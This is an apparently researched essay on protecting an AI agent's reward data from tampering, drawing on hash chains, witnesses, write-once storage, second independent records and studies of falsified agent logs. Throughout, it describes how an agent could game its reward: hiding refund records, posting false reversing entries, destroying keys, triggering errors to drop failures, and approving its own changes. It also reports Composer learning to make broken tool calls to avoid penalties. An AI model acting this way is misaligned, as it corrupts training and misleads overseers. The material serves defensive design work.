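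The number of witness signatures the training job should require depends on how many witnesses might be dishonest. Suppose there are three witnesses and the job requires two signatures. A split view then needs two signatures on each version of the log, so at least one witness must sign both. One corrupt witness is enough if the two honest ones each see a different version. In general, any two groups of $k$ witnesses out of $n$ share at least $2k - n$ members, and a split view requires all the shared members to be corrupt. If the job requires all three signatures, the operator has to corrupt all three witnesses, but one offline witness can then hold up training.

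A witness who signs a root normally sees none of the records beneath it, so the witness can't tell whether they are true. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement for computer benchmarks, in which a second physical device repeats the measurement and co-signs only if the results are identical. A witness for reward data can't confirm records this way, because nobody can rerun a customer's decision to renew.

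### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency uses Merkle logs to record the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. Browsers trust hundreds of organisations to issue these certificates, and a mistaken or corrupt issuer could give an impostor a certificate for somebody else's site. Public logs let site owners find such certificates, and the owners have their own reasons to check. A company's internal reward log would have no such readers unless the company assigned someone to check it.

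*NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) notes that the Certificate Transparency specification identifies the split view and calls for participants to exchange signed roots, but leaves the method of exchange to future work. Syta and colleagues later supplied witness co-signing as an alternative. Even a widely deployed transparency log may therefore offer weaker protection against split views than its proofs suggest.

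Logs also fail by accident. In 2021, a single flipped bit corrupted one entry's hash in Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert. The entries it served no longer hashed to the root it had signed, and outside monitors noticed. Because the faulty root was already public, DigiCert couldn't repair the log quietly, so it closed the log to new certificates. A company that finds a mismatch in its reward log should consider a hardware fault before it blames the agent.

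Experience with these logs also suggests some rules for the training job. Certificate Transparency advises readers to verify an inclusion proof for every record they use. A reader who skipped the proof would not notice that an operator had altered a record, even if the operator had not updated the hashes. Readers should also keep their own copies of old roots.

An inclusion proof cannot show that a contradictory record is absent. Suppose the company logs payment and refund notices separately as they arrive. An agent that controlled the database could give the reward job the payment for R-0418, with a valid proof, and withhold the later refund. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) rates proof of absence as impractical for a plain log because the reader has to go through all of it. The paper proposes a second tree, indexed by key, which here could prove the current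 value for each renewal. At 30,000 renewals a month, the reward job could read the whole log instead.

For larger logs, Crosby and Wallach offer another way to detect withheld records. They label each record, combine the labels at each branch of the tree, and include them in the hashes. If refunds carried a flag, every branch containing a refund would carry it too. The reward job could request all refunds, and the log server would have to prove that each branch it skipped contained none. This works only for refunds that were logged.

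### Two systems that log AI agents

*Agent Flight Recorder* combines a hash chain with Merkle trees and a public ledger. It records each tool call or delegated task, builds a tree over every 100 events, and hashes the tree's root $M_t$ together with the previous result:

$$R_t = H(M_t,\, R_{t-1}).$$

It then posts $R_t$ to a blockchain. If someone deletes a whole batch of 100, the next batch's link has nothing to match.

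The researchers measured the overhead mainly on synthetic workloads of 10,000 events. The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging, so the protection added about 27. (The abstract gives the total, 48, as the amount added.) Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. About one event in a hundred took far longer, around 30 milliseconds, because it closed a batch and triggered the signing of a ledger entry. On 38 events from real runs of a coding agent, the protection added a median of 14 microseconds. This would not noticeably slow an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer.

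The researchers tested each attack at ten positions in the log. The chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed those at the last event, which has no successor. Adding the tree raised detection to ten out of ten. Only the version with the ledger detected a fork, where the log splits into two internally valid histories. The percentages make these results look stronger than they are. The chain's 90% detection rate evidently reflects an attacker who didn't recompute the later hashes. The researchers also acknowledge that detecting a cut at the end of the log after a break-in requires a copy on another machine.

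*Agent Flight Recorder* also lists completeness as a non-goal. An action that bypasses the recorder leaves no trace, and the log doesn't show whether an event was suppressed within a batch. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed architecture for investigating failures of AI agents, numbers the entries on each monitored channel so that a missing one leaves a gap, but this doesn't cover unmonitored channels. *Agent Flight Recorder* has two further limits that matter for reward data. If the company loses the stored events, the ledger proves that a log existed but can't restore it. An operator, or an agent acting with the operator's access, can also delay a checkpoint to lengthen the window for tampering, so someone has to watch for late checkpoints.

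Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric packages a whole agent run into one signed file, adds an RFC 3161 timestamp, and enters the file in a Merkle log whose checkpoints witnesses can co-sign. A file averaged 76 KB, so a day with 1,000 renewal sessions would need about 76 MB of storage. The effect on run time is less clear. Over 100 paired runs, the median duration was 1.8% shorter with recording, so ordinary variation was larger than any effect of recording. In a follow-up on a dedicated machine, recording added a fixed delay of about 4.6 seconds per process. Seyedkazemi Ardebili does not report the overhead of signing and timestamping.

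Under load from 314 machines, the server accepted about 61.6 files a second regardless of traffic, and the slowest 1% of uploads at peak took nearly 27 seconds or more. It lost none of the 41,774 files it accepted. Such a queue would not be a problem for the renewals company, but at a larger company it would keep evidence on the agent's machine for longer.

Verification rejected all three kinds of tampering in the test suite: a changed field, a missing signature and an altered timestamp. The evaluation did not cover the witnesses. Seyedkazemi Ardebili also lists what a user has to trust, including the software that captures events, the local store that holds them before upload, and whoever keeps the signing key. Anyone with that key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. An earlier build of the capture software recorded no network calls, file events or human approvals in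 any real run, and it reported no error.

Both evaluations used scripted tampering, not an AI agent trying to defeat the log. They therefore show what tampering the cryptography detects and how much overhead it adds, but not how well the surrounding software would withstand a capable agent.

### What a public ledger adds, and its price

Every reader of a blockchain sees the same posted roots, so readers can detect a split view without exchanging checkpoints. If two conflicting roots appear for the same batch, *Agent Flight Recorder* treats the earlier one as valid and the later one as evidence of misbehaviour. The root also survives if the company or its accountant goes out of business. The main advantage is that two organisations in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust.

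The price depends heavily on which ledger the company uses. The *Agent Flight Recorder* team measured the computation needed to post a root on a test network and estimated fees of about $6.89 per root on Ethereum and $0.0023 on a rollup, a cheaper network that settles its transactions on Ethereum in bulk. Both estimates assume particular fee levels and an ether price of $2,500. At those prices, the renewals company would pay:

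| Checkpoint interval | Renewals exposed | Yearly cost on Ethereum | Yearly cost on a rollup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One day | 1,000 | $2,500 | $0.84 |
| One hour | 42 | $60,000 | $20 |
| One minute | 0.7 | $3.6 million | $1,200 |

So the fees need not be an obstacle, but a ledger checks less than a witness does. The contract in *Agent Flight Recorder* stores whatever root it receives, along with a link to the previous one. It doesn't require a consistency proof, and readers have to check the links themselves. The company must also tell readers which ledger account is its own and keep the records available to them. When the ledger is unreachable, the agent keeps working without outside commitments, and the window grows.

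The team recommends public ledgers only where the parties have no neutral intermediary, though it bases this on argument rather than on tests against the alternatives. Where a company and its auditor already trust a timestamping authority or a transparency log, the team suggests that using it may be cheaper and simpler. The renewals company is in that position. It wants to protect its training data from its own agent, and an accountant who receives a checkpoint every few minutes and demands a consistency proof each time would serve it better than a ledger that nobody reads.

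## Write-once storage

An accountant's checkpoint can show that somebody changed a record, but it can't restore the original. Write-once storage prevents anyone from altering or deleting a record until its retention period ends, so the original should still exist when a check fails. It protects a record from alteration only after the record is stored, and omissions, false entries and rule changes need other defences.

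### What enforces the refusal

A recordable optical disc physically prevents overwriting because the drive changes the disc irreversibly when it records data. In an IBM research report, *Content Immutable Storage*, Hsu, Huang and Ong (2004) explained why such discs no longer suited large archives. The discs' capacity and speed had improved little, so companies had to manage ever more of them and couldn't find particular records quickly. Write-once tape holds more in the same space, but a reader can't jump straight to a record.

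*AU-9 Protection of Audit Information* reproduces a NIST note that classes CD-R, DVD-R and BD-R discs as write-once media. The note classes tape cartridges and USB drives with a protection switch as only write-protected, since someone can flip the switch back.

By 2004, several vendors were selling ordinary rewritable disks with software that refused to overwrite records. Hsu and colleagues thought this too weak against insiders, because nobody can be sure that a large, complex program is correct. If the code that blocks overwriting shares memory with the code that manages files, a fault in the file manager can disable the protection. They wanted a small enforcement component with a simple interface and some custom hardware. The disk controller is a natural place for it, because it carries out every read and write. They also wanted physical locks to bind the component to the disks so that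 nobody could bypass it.

### A lock that administrators can lift, and one they can't

Most companies would now rent this protection from a cloud provider. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes the version in Amazon S3, a cloud storage service that keeps files as "objects" in containers called buckets. Object Lock requires versioning, under which saving a file under an existing name creates a new version and leaves the old one in place. The lock protects one version at a time, in one of three ways:

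| | Governance mode | Compliance mode | Legal hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it ends | On a set date | On a set date | When someone removes it |
| Who can lift it early | Users with a special permission | Nobody, including the account's root user | Users with the legal-hold permission |
| How to destroy the record before then | Use the bypass | Delete the whole AWS account | Remove the hold, if no other lock applies |

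A governance-mode override needs the special permission and an explicit instruction in the request. Amazon's web console adds that instruction by default, so an administrator with the permission can delete a locked record there like any other. An agent with that administrator's credentials could do the same. Compliance mode is therefore the better choice for reward data, preferably in a separate account that neither the agent nor its platform can close.

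The drawback is that users can extend a compliance-mode lock but not shorten it, so a company that mistakenly enters ten years instead of one has to keep the records for ten. AWS suggests testing retention settings in governance mode first.

The lock has to outlast the 30-day refund window, the training run and any later investigation. If the company doesn't know how long that will be, it can place an event hold with a duration of, say, one year. The record then stays locked until the company retires the model that learned from it and releases the hold, and for one year after that.

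### What regulators and standards ask for

The best-known legal model is US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 17a-4(f), which governs how brokers keep electronic records. The rule used to require write-once storage. In October 2022 the SEC (2022) added an alternative that it considered closer to current practice, and SEC staff give 3 May 2023 as the compliance date.

The current federal regulations, as published online in the eCFR, let a broker keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must record every modification and deletion, when it happened and, if applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to recreate the original record.

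This alternative replaces tamper resistance with tamper evidence. If someone deleted the refund for R-0418, the trail would show the deletion and the company could restore the row. But an agent that controlled both the database and the trail could remove the refund from both. The SEC's rule also requires a senior officer or an unaffiliated third party, whom a regulator can hold to account, to sign an undertaking to supply the records if the firm fails to. An agent can't give a meaningful undertaking of that kind. A company that chooses an audit trail for reward data should therefore lock the trail itself or send its checkpoints outside.

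NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers similar ground in control AU-9, on protecting audit information. The table shows five of the additions to the basic control, as reproduced by the website Open Security Architecture:

| Addition to AU-9 | Level of system it applies to | Use in the renewals pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware write-once media | Optional | Payment and refund notices go to storage that cannot overwrite them |
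| Physically separate system | High | The notices sit on a different machine from the agent |
| Cryptographic protection | High | Hashes and signatures cover the notices |
| Few people manage the logging | Moderate and high | Most administrators cannot change what the collector records |
| Dual authorization | Optional | Two people must approve moving or deleting notices |

STIGViewer's *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components* explains that storing audit records on a separate system helps keep a break-in on the audited system from also compromising them. Tenable's *Dual Authorization* describes the last addition in the table as two-person control. It covers moving records as well as deleting them, which makes sense here because the reward job would miss a refund file moved to a folder it doesn't read, just as it would miss a deleted one.

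These controls grew out of experience with human insiders and intruders, but a small set of tests suggests they are also relevant to agents. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, built a gateway that runs on a separate machine and approves or refuses an agent's actions. In four live tests, a language model attempted dangerous actions, including deleting the audit log, and the gateway refused them all. Kodathala staged these cases, so they show that a model may issue such a command, but not that it would do so to raise its own reward.

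### Ways around a locked record

A record is easiest to falsify before it is locked. As with a hash chain, locking only finished records would leave them exposed during the 30-day wait, so the renewals company should lock every payment and refund notice on arrival. Brokers have a similar but smaller gap. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), the audit trail must cover a broker's final daily record of trades, but not each update during the day.

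In *Fossilization*, a companion to the IBM report, Hsu and Ong (2004) trusted the creation of records, arguing that anyone who knew in advance which record to falsify would do better to influence the event being recorded. A renewals agent can do both, by talking some customers out of refunds and keeping the remaining refunds from reaching the collector.

A lock also depends on the clock that measures its retention period. On a storage device in the company's own office, an administrator could release every one-year lock by setting the clock forward two years. An agent with the same access could then delete the refunds. A cloud customer can't change Amazon's clock and has to trust Amazon to keep it accurate.

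S3's retention is easier to get around, because a retention period set on an individual object overrides the bucket's default. An agent that controlled the collector and had permission to set retention could save refund notices with a one-day lock and delete them two days later. The company can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period in the bucket's policy, provided the agent can't edit the policy. Sion and Chen (2012) considered existing products vulnerable to insiders, so in *Fighting Mallory the Insider* they used trusted hardware close to the data to support retention.

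An agent can also keep the reward job from reading the locked record without changing that record. Suppose a file named `refunds-15-august` lists that day's 40 refunds. The agent saves an empty file under the same name. S3 keeps the old version locked but makes the empty one current, so a job that requests the file by name gets the empty one. Alternatively, the agent sends a simple delete request. S3 reports success and places a "delete marker" on top of the locked version, and the file appears to be gone. If the reward job treats a missing file as a day without refunds, all 40 renewals earn a reward of 1.

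Hsu and Ong described this weakness for indexes in general. Anyone who can edit the index that leads to a record can hide the record without touching it. The same applies to metadata, such as the list of blocks that make up a file, and to any software between the storage and the reader. They concluded that write-once storage alone adds effectively nothing to trust. That seems too strong for reward data, because an auditor who suspects a problem can still find the original by searching everything. Hsu and Ong thought such a search was impractical at the volumes large organisations kept, but the renewals company has only 30,000 renewals a month to search.

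Their remedy was to put the index in write-once storage too, and design it so that adding a record never changes how readers find earlier ones. On S3, the collector could write each notice's version number into a hash-chained log, and the reward job could request that exact version. Hsu and Ong also proposed retrieving each record just after writing it, by the route a reader would use, and comparing it with the original. They suggested that auditors install their own clean copy of the delivery software.

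The reward job probably reads a table that combines payments, refunds and agent sessions, rather than the notices themselves. Somebody with write access to that table can change a reward while every original stays locked. Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric deals with a similar problem by keeping an index of agent runs that it can always rebuild from the original recordings. Importing the same recording twice gives the same result. The renewals company could likewise rebuild its reward table from the locked notices before each training run.

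NovaFabric also reports an error when its importer finds a link where a recording's index data should be, instead of treating the data as empty. The reward job needs to do the same when a refund file is missing or unreadable, because this pipeline counts the absence of a refund as success.

Moving records to new storage creates another risk because the copying software can drop or change some of them. *MoPS* (2017), a protection scheme for long-term archives, checks the old proof for each document before the move and the new protection after it. The company should also compare record counts and hashes between the old and new stores, and keep the old one locked until the checks are finished.

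### Correcting a record that nobody can change

Honest records sometimes need to change as well. Bookkeepers handle this by leaving the old entry alone and adding a reversing entry that cancels it. Suppose the customer behind R-0418 pays on 3 August and receives a refund on day 12:

| Entry | Date | Amount | Refers to | Balance | Reward if no more entries follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
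| 1 | 3 August | +$120 | None | $120 | 1 |
| 2 | 15 August | −$120 | Entry 1 | $0 | 0 |

Both entries stay locked. After the 30 days, the reward job adds the amounts and gives a reward of 1 if the total equals the price and 0 otherwise. Each entry should show when the event happened and when it was recorded. If the refund happened on day 12 but the notice arrived on day 35, the reward job can use these dates to recompute the reward correctly and store the new result beside the old one.

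This method moves the risk from editing old entries to adding new ones. An agent that could write reversing entries might post a third entry for +$120, with the explanation "refund recorded in error". The balance would return to $120 and the reward to 1. If the agent did this for every refund, the rewards would be the same as if it had deleted all the refunds, but every original entry would be intact and every hash correct.

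The agent should therefore have no permission to write reversing entries. Refund entries should come from the payment processor. Because an entry that cancels a refund raises a reward, it should require approval from two employees and a matching notice from the processor. For brokers that use write-once storage, Rule 17a-4(f) requires an audit system that provides accountability for entering records and making any changes to them. The renewals company needs the same information to tell a genuine correction from a false one.

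Two-person approval works only if the software can verify that the proposer and the approver are different people. Before version 0.107, one of NovaFabric's experimental approval steps created a key for any new identity, so one person could propose a change and approve it under a second name. An agent that could create accounts might use the same flaw to approve its own corrections.

### Erasing personal data while keeping the chain

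Payment records contain personal data, and European data protection law (the GDPR) gives people a right to have such data erased in some circumstances. This right conflicts with storage that prevents deletion. *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* addresses a closely related problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, adopted the final version in July 2026.

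Reversing entries don't always satisfy the law either. Perez-Taboada, summarising the 2025 draft, noted that new entries should correct old data unless the correction requires deletion. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* reports that under the final text, too, some corrections may require erasure, and criticises the board for not working through the practical consequences.

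The usual answer is to encrypt each customer's personal data under a separate key, lock the encrypted record, and keep the key elsewhere. To erase the data, the company destroys the key. Nobody can then read the data, but the encrypted bytes stay in place, so their hashes still match. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) recommends such keys because they preserve the hash chain.

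Kodathala's aiAuthZ achieves a similar result differently. It encrypts sensitive fields under a single master key, and its hash chain covers digests of the content, not the encrypted fields. Once a row passes its retention period, the software clears the encrypted fields, marks the row as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The chain still verifies because the hashes never covered the cleared fields. This requires an editable row, so it wouldn't work unchanged in a compliance-mode bucket, where the company would need a separate key for each customer.

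Destroying a key is easy to get wrong. *Agent Flight Recorder* describes a design that derives each event's key from a parent key, and warns that deleting only the derived key achieves nothing because anyone with the parent can compute it again. An earlier NovaFabric command reported successful erasure without erasing anything. Its replacement, which is still experimental, does destroy the customer's key, but the encryption doesn't cover some kinds of data, such as binary files. A legal hold also blocks erasure, and at present a single active hold delays it for every customer. If the renewals company used such a hold to investigate suspicious rewards, unrelated customers would have to wait for their data to be erased.

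Deleting an encryption key may not erase the data permanently. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that EDPB guidelines warn this protects the data only until someone breaks the encryption. A storage lock with an end date limits that risk better than a blockchain that keeps everything indefinitely.

For reward data, the company should leave the amounts, dates and refund codes outside the encrypted part so that it can still recompute the reward after erasing the customer's name and contact details. Together, those fields may still identify someone, in which case the law may require the company to erase them too.

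The company also has to control who can order an erasure. Suppose the whole record is encrypted and the reward job skips records it can't read. An agent that could destroy keys might do so for the 40 customers who received refunds. Only 960 of the day's 1,000 renewals would then count, and the average reward would rise from 0.76 to 0.79. The chain would still verify, and the 40 erasures would look lawful in the log.

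## Missing and false entries, and why a second writer matters

Hash chains, checkpoints and storage locks protect only the entries that some program has written to the log, whether true or false. If an agent wrongly erases 40 refunded customers, an auditor can still question the 40 entries in the log, but has no entry to question for a refund that was never logged.

An entry can also contain too little information to be useful. *Auditable Agents* (2026) separates action coverage (whether relevant actions appear in an agent's record at all) from record fidelity (whether each entry keeps enough fields to reconstruct what happened). In its example, a log records a database call but not the query or the data returned. Similarly, if a refund row had no renewal number, the reward job couldn't match the refund to a renewal, so that renewal would still earn a reward of 1.

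### Logs that verify and are still wrong

The best evidence comes from coding agents. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied the harness, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and records each run. They added a hash chain to the record kept by aider, an open-source coding assistant, and then made aider falsify that record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never produced, which said that every test had passed. The chain verified in all 28 runs because it was computed from what the harness had written.

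The researchers planted these faults and treated the harness, not the model, as the suspect. Their records also described task runs, not rewards. The result about the chain should still apply to reward records, since a hash doesn't depend on what the data mean.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, lost entries even when nobody interfered with it. It accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several calls in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found calls missing from the records of 19 of 28 unmodified runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although the records looked complete. In all, 37 of 412 calls were missing. Of these, 21 came from replies with several calls, 14 had a rejected argument, and the researchers couldn't explain the other two. Across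 five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

These gaps would affect rewards computed from such files. If a rule deducted points for malformed tool calls, the model would lose none for the refused ones, because the files don't record them.

The team also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none with a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. Three kept an append-only log, one of them with a checksum, but the framework itself wrote the log. The other thirteen kept no such log. A language model judged each framework from its source code and quoted the relevant lines. A model from another company gave the same judgement on 15 of the 16 and partial credit on the last. Human annotators checked some of the audit's other findings but not this one. The audit excluded products whose source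 code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

### What a careful reader notices

Dai and colleagues tested whether readers can spot a false record by its content. In each of 115 records, they deleted, changed or added one entry. They refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, couldn't reliably pick the altered one. Three language models and 20 people then judged one version at a time, with three people judging each record.

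| Reader | Altered records flagged | Clean records flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five clean records. Claude did best overall, but even its results would be hard to use. If the renewals company asked it to review a day's 1,000 session records, 10 of them false, at these rates it would flag about 56 records. Only 5 of those would be false, and it would miss the other 5 false ones.

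Omissions were even harder to detect. The researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the aider records were faithful. Claude judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but it also misjudged 5 of 13 faithful records. DeepSeek judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful and misjudged 11 of 14 faithful records. The invented paragraph was easier to catch because it described a test run whose output appeared nowhere in the record. Claude flagged it all 14 times when asked directly. When asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted the paragraph every time as the agent's own report.

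The models named the software fault the agent had been asked to fix in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, what share of their citations rested on more than the agent's word. A model that reviews reward data could therefore give a confident, well-cited account of a false record.

### Why a better log cannot fill the gap

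Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of reading the log can solve this problem. The proof concerns claims that every action of a certain kind complied with a policy. An auditor applies a rule to the records, and the rule returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own records and may leave actions out.

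Suppose the renewals company claims that every refund in August reduced the agent's reward, and the auditor has only the company's log. That log contains 1,240 refunds, each with the correct reduction. Two histories would fit it. In history $w_1$, those were the only refunds. In history $w_2$, the agent also refunded R-0417 through the old payment account, and nothing recorded it. The claim is true in $w_1$ and false in $w_2$. If $r(w)$ stands for the records the auditor reads in history $w$, and $f$ for the auditor's rule, then

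$$r(w_1) = r(w_2) \;\Rightarrow\; f(r(w_1)) = f(r(w_2)).$$

The rule must give the same verdict in both histories. "Supported" would be wrong in $w_2$ and "contradicted" would be wrong in $w_1$, so a sound rule has to return "undecidable".

How well the company protects the log makes no difference, because the same 1,240 rows produce the same hashes, signatures and checkpoints in both histories, even if an outsider holds the checkpoints. Zhao therefore concludes that records from the audited party alone can never support a claim of full compliance. The argument is almost a tautology, but it rules out every remedy that only seals the log more tightly.

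Disproving a claim takes much less evidence. A single refund in the payment processor's records with no matching reduction in a complete reward log contradicts the company's claim, regardless of what else is missing.

### Comparing two records in both directions

An outside record that includes the extra refund would distinguish the two histories. Dai and colleagues built such a record for their coding agents. A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so they logged every message between harness and model, and every process the harness started or file it changed. They kept these entries in a hash-chained ledger outside the harness, with timestamps from a public service.

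If $L$ is the set of entries in the ledger and $R$ the set in the harness's own record, the comparison looks for two kinds of difference:

$$L \setminus R = \text{entries missing from the record}, \qquad R \setminus L = \text{entries the ledger cannot confirm}.$$

A company needs to trace records in both directions. Tracing every refund from the processor into the database can reveal omissions, but it would never uncover an invented payment. Tracing every recorded payment back to the processor can reveal invented and altered entries, but it would never uncover a missing refund.

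A script made the comparison, with a short list of exemptions for text that each harness legitimately writes itself. The results were far better than those of any reader:

| Test | False records reported | Clean records flagged as containing false entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Altered records from DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 with fewer exemptions |
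| Altered records from GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The same test on two more harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The 1 in 115 figure makes the method look better than it is, because the researchers wrote some of the exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions they had named beforehand, the script flagged 37 clean records. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness never sends a run's last tool output back to the model, so the ledger of messages doesn't contain it.

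The GPT-5.5 test is fairer because the team fixed every rule and exemption before the runs began. The search for missing entries flagged 15 of the 84 clean records, but these were SWE-agent records that had in fact lost tool calls. When the researchers compared clean records with the ledger from a different run, the script flagged all of them, so overly loose rules don't explain the zero counts.

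There were no false alarms in 140 records (84 plus 56), but that is still a limited sample. A method that raises false alarms on about 2% of records would have roughly a one in twenty chance of raising none in a sample this size. At that rate, 1,000 sessions a day would produce about 20 false alarms.

The team also gave a language model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add one false entry to each of 100 records without being caught. All 65 attempts that used new text failed. The other 35 copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, and all of them passed because the script checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how often. A stricter version that counted repeats caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. For the renewals company, the equivalent would be recording one genuine payment twice, so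 each payment from the processor should support only one reward.

The extra logging added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

All of this evidence comes from coding tasks of at most seven minutes. Dai and colleagues did not test reward data or an agent that was trying to raise its own reward. The comparison method should still work for reward data, since it only needs two lists of the same events. Detection rates may differ, because payments and refunds reach a company differently from how messages pass between a model and its harness.

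### When the second writer is wrong

Zhao's model assumes that the independent writer accurately records whatever passes through it and that the audited party can't alter those records. It also assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never invents them, which is unsafe for reward data because an agent might post 200 false payments. If the agent can invent actions, the company's log is even less reliable, because it may contain false entries as well as omit real actions. An auditor then can't treat the agent's own entry as proof that something happened.

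A second writer can accurately copy information that is already false. Dai and colleagues built a harness that changed failing test results to passes before either the model or the record received them, so the log of messages contained the false results too. But the log of processes held each test program's exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The exit codes revealed the false results in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to hide, and raised no alarm in 14 honest runs. The renewals company would face the same problem if its second writer copied refund statuses from the support desk's software, so it needs a record of the money itself.

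An accurate record may also fail to show who acted. In an example that Zhao constructed, an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its log, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway's record doesn't show which, so the verdict on that email is "undecidable" until another record identifies the sender. If staff and the agent share one login at the payment processor, the company won't be able to tell who issued a refund that is missing from the agent's log.

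Someone also controls the second record, and it may be incomplete. In *Hearsay*, the people running the experiment could have rewritten their own ledger, so they asked the model's provider for its copies of the calls. For the main GPT-5.5 test, all 708 copies matched the ledger byte for byte. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 426 of 584 copies. Those 426 matched, but outsiders could not confirm the other 158. A company that relies on another party's records should find out in advance how complete they are and how long they are kept.

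Perfect accuracy in the second record matters less than whether the agent can influence its errors. Suppose a payment processor's feed loses 1% of refunds at random. If the agent hid all 40 of a day's refunds from the database, the feed would still show about 39 or 40 of them. But if the feed covers only one payment account and the agent can send refunds through another, all 40 can be missing from both records, even if the feed is accurate about every refund it handles.

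### Composer's discarded failures

Training can also ignore part of a second record that is complete and untouched. This happened at Cursor, whose coding model Composer learns from real users' reactions. Jackson and colleagues report that the company originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

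The company's account describes this as deliberate, but the training arithmetic can produce it without any plan. Imagine a policy that either attempts a task, with probability $p$ of success, or makes a broken tool call. Both actions start out equally likely. Success earns 1 and failure 0, the average reward stays at 0.76, and the step size is 0.1. If training discards broken calls, only the attempts change the policy, and the expected change in the score for attempting is

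$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times (p - 0.76) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.025\,(p - 0.76).$$

This is negative for any task with less than a 76% chance of success. Training therefore penalises attempts at such tasks, which makes the policy less likely to attempt them and more likely to make a broken call, even though a broken call never earns anything.

Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. In the small model, giving each broken call a reward of 0 adds $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.038 = 0.019$ to the expected change, which becomes $0.025p$. That is positive whenever the task has any chance of success, so the policy learns to attempt the task. Composer's real training is far more complicated, but the fix works in the same way, by penalizing broken calls.

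An intact log would not have exposed the problem, because the broken calls really happened and nobody needed to alter or delete their records. A hash chain over every transcript would have verified, and an outside ledger of Composer's messages would have matched. The pipeline's own rule removed the failures between storage and reward calculation. To notice this, a company has to compare the number of tasks started with the number that received a reward.

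The renewals company would have the same weakness if its reward job skipped sessions that ended in a software error. An agent that triggered an error whenever a customer declined would keep those failures out of its average. Scoring sessions that end in an error as failures removes the benefit of triggering one.

Missing outcomes aren't always so easy to score. Cursor based part of Composer's reward on the edits it made. Composer wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some of those questions were presumably useful, so Cursor couldn't count them all as failures. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function before the editing rate collapsed.

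Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such exploits harder to get away with, because each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. That may be true of bad code that a user rejects, but it is less true of a discarded example, because the user's annoyance never affects the reward.

### Where to put the second writer

Zhao recommends sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control, such as a gateway, and having that component write the second record. The best place is a point that every relevant action has to pass. For a coding agent, that includes its connection to the model. For the renewals agent, the model's messages are the wrong place to look, because a refund on day 12 happens long after the conversation has ended. The company needs records from where customers enter the process and where money moves:

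| Event | Independent record | Way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A customer enters the renewal process | The system that assigns customers gives each a number before the agent's session starts | The agent contacts customers outside assigned sessions |
| A customer pays | The payment processor's own list of payments | The company accepts the event collector's copy instead |
| A customer receives a refund | Lists from every account that can send money back | The agent uses an old account that nobody checks |
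| A session receives a reward | A count of rewards, compared with the customers assigned | A filter removes sessions before they reach the count |

The count of customers assigned at the start is the simplest of these safeguards and perhaps the most useful. If the system assigned 1,000 customers and only 800 sessions have rewards, 200 outcomes need an explanation. This comparison works even if nobody predicted how sessions might disappear. Checking payments and refunds with banks and customers can then test whether the recorded outcomes are accurate.

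Any other route needs to be closed or watched. In the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit led through their logging program, and no other connection succeeded. They also gave the harness and the outside logger separate database accounts. In earlier runs, the two shared one account, so a harness could have added false rows under the outside logger's name, although none did. The renewals company could close the old payment account and keep the remaining payment credentials in a gateway, so that the agent can request a refund but can't send one by another route.

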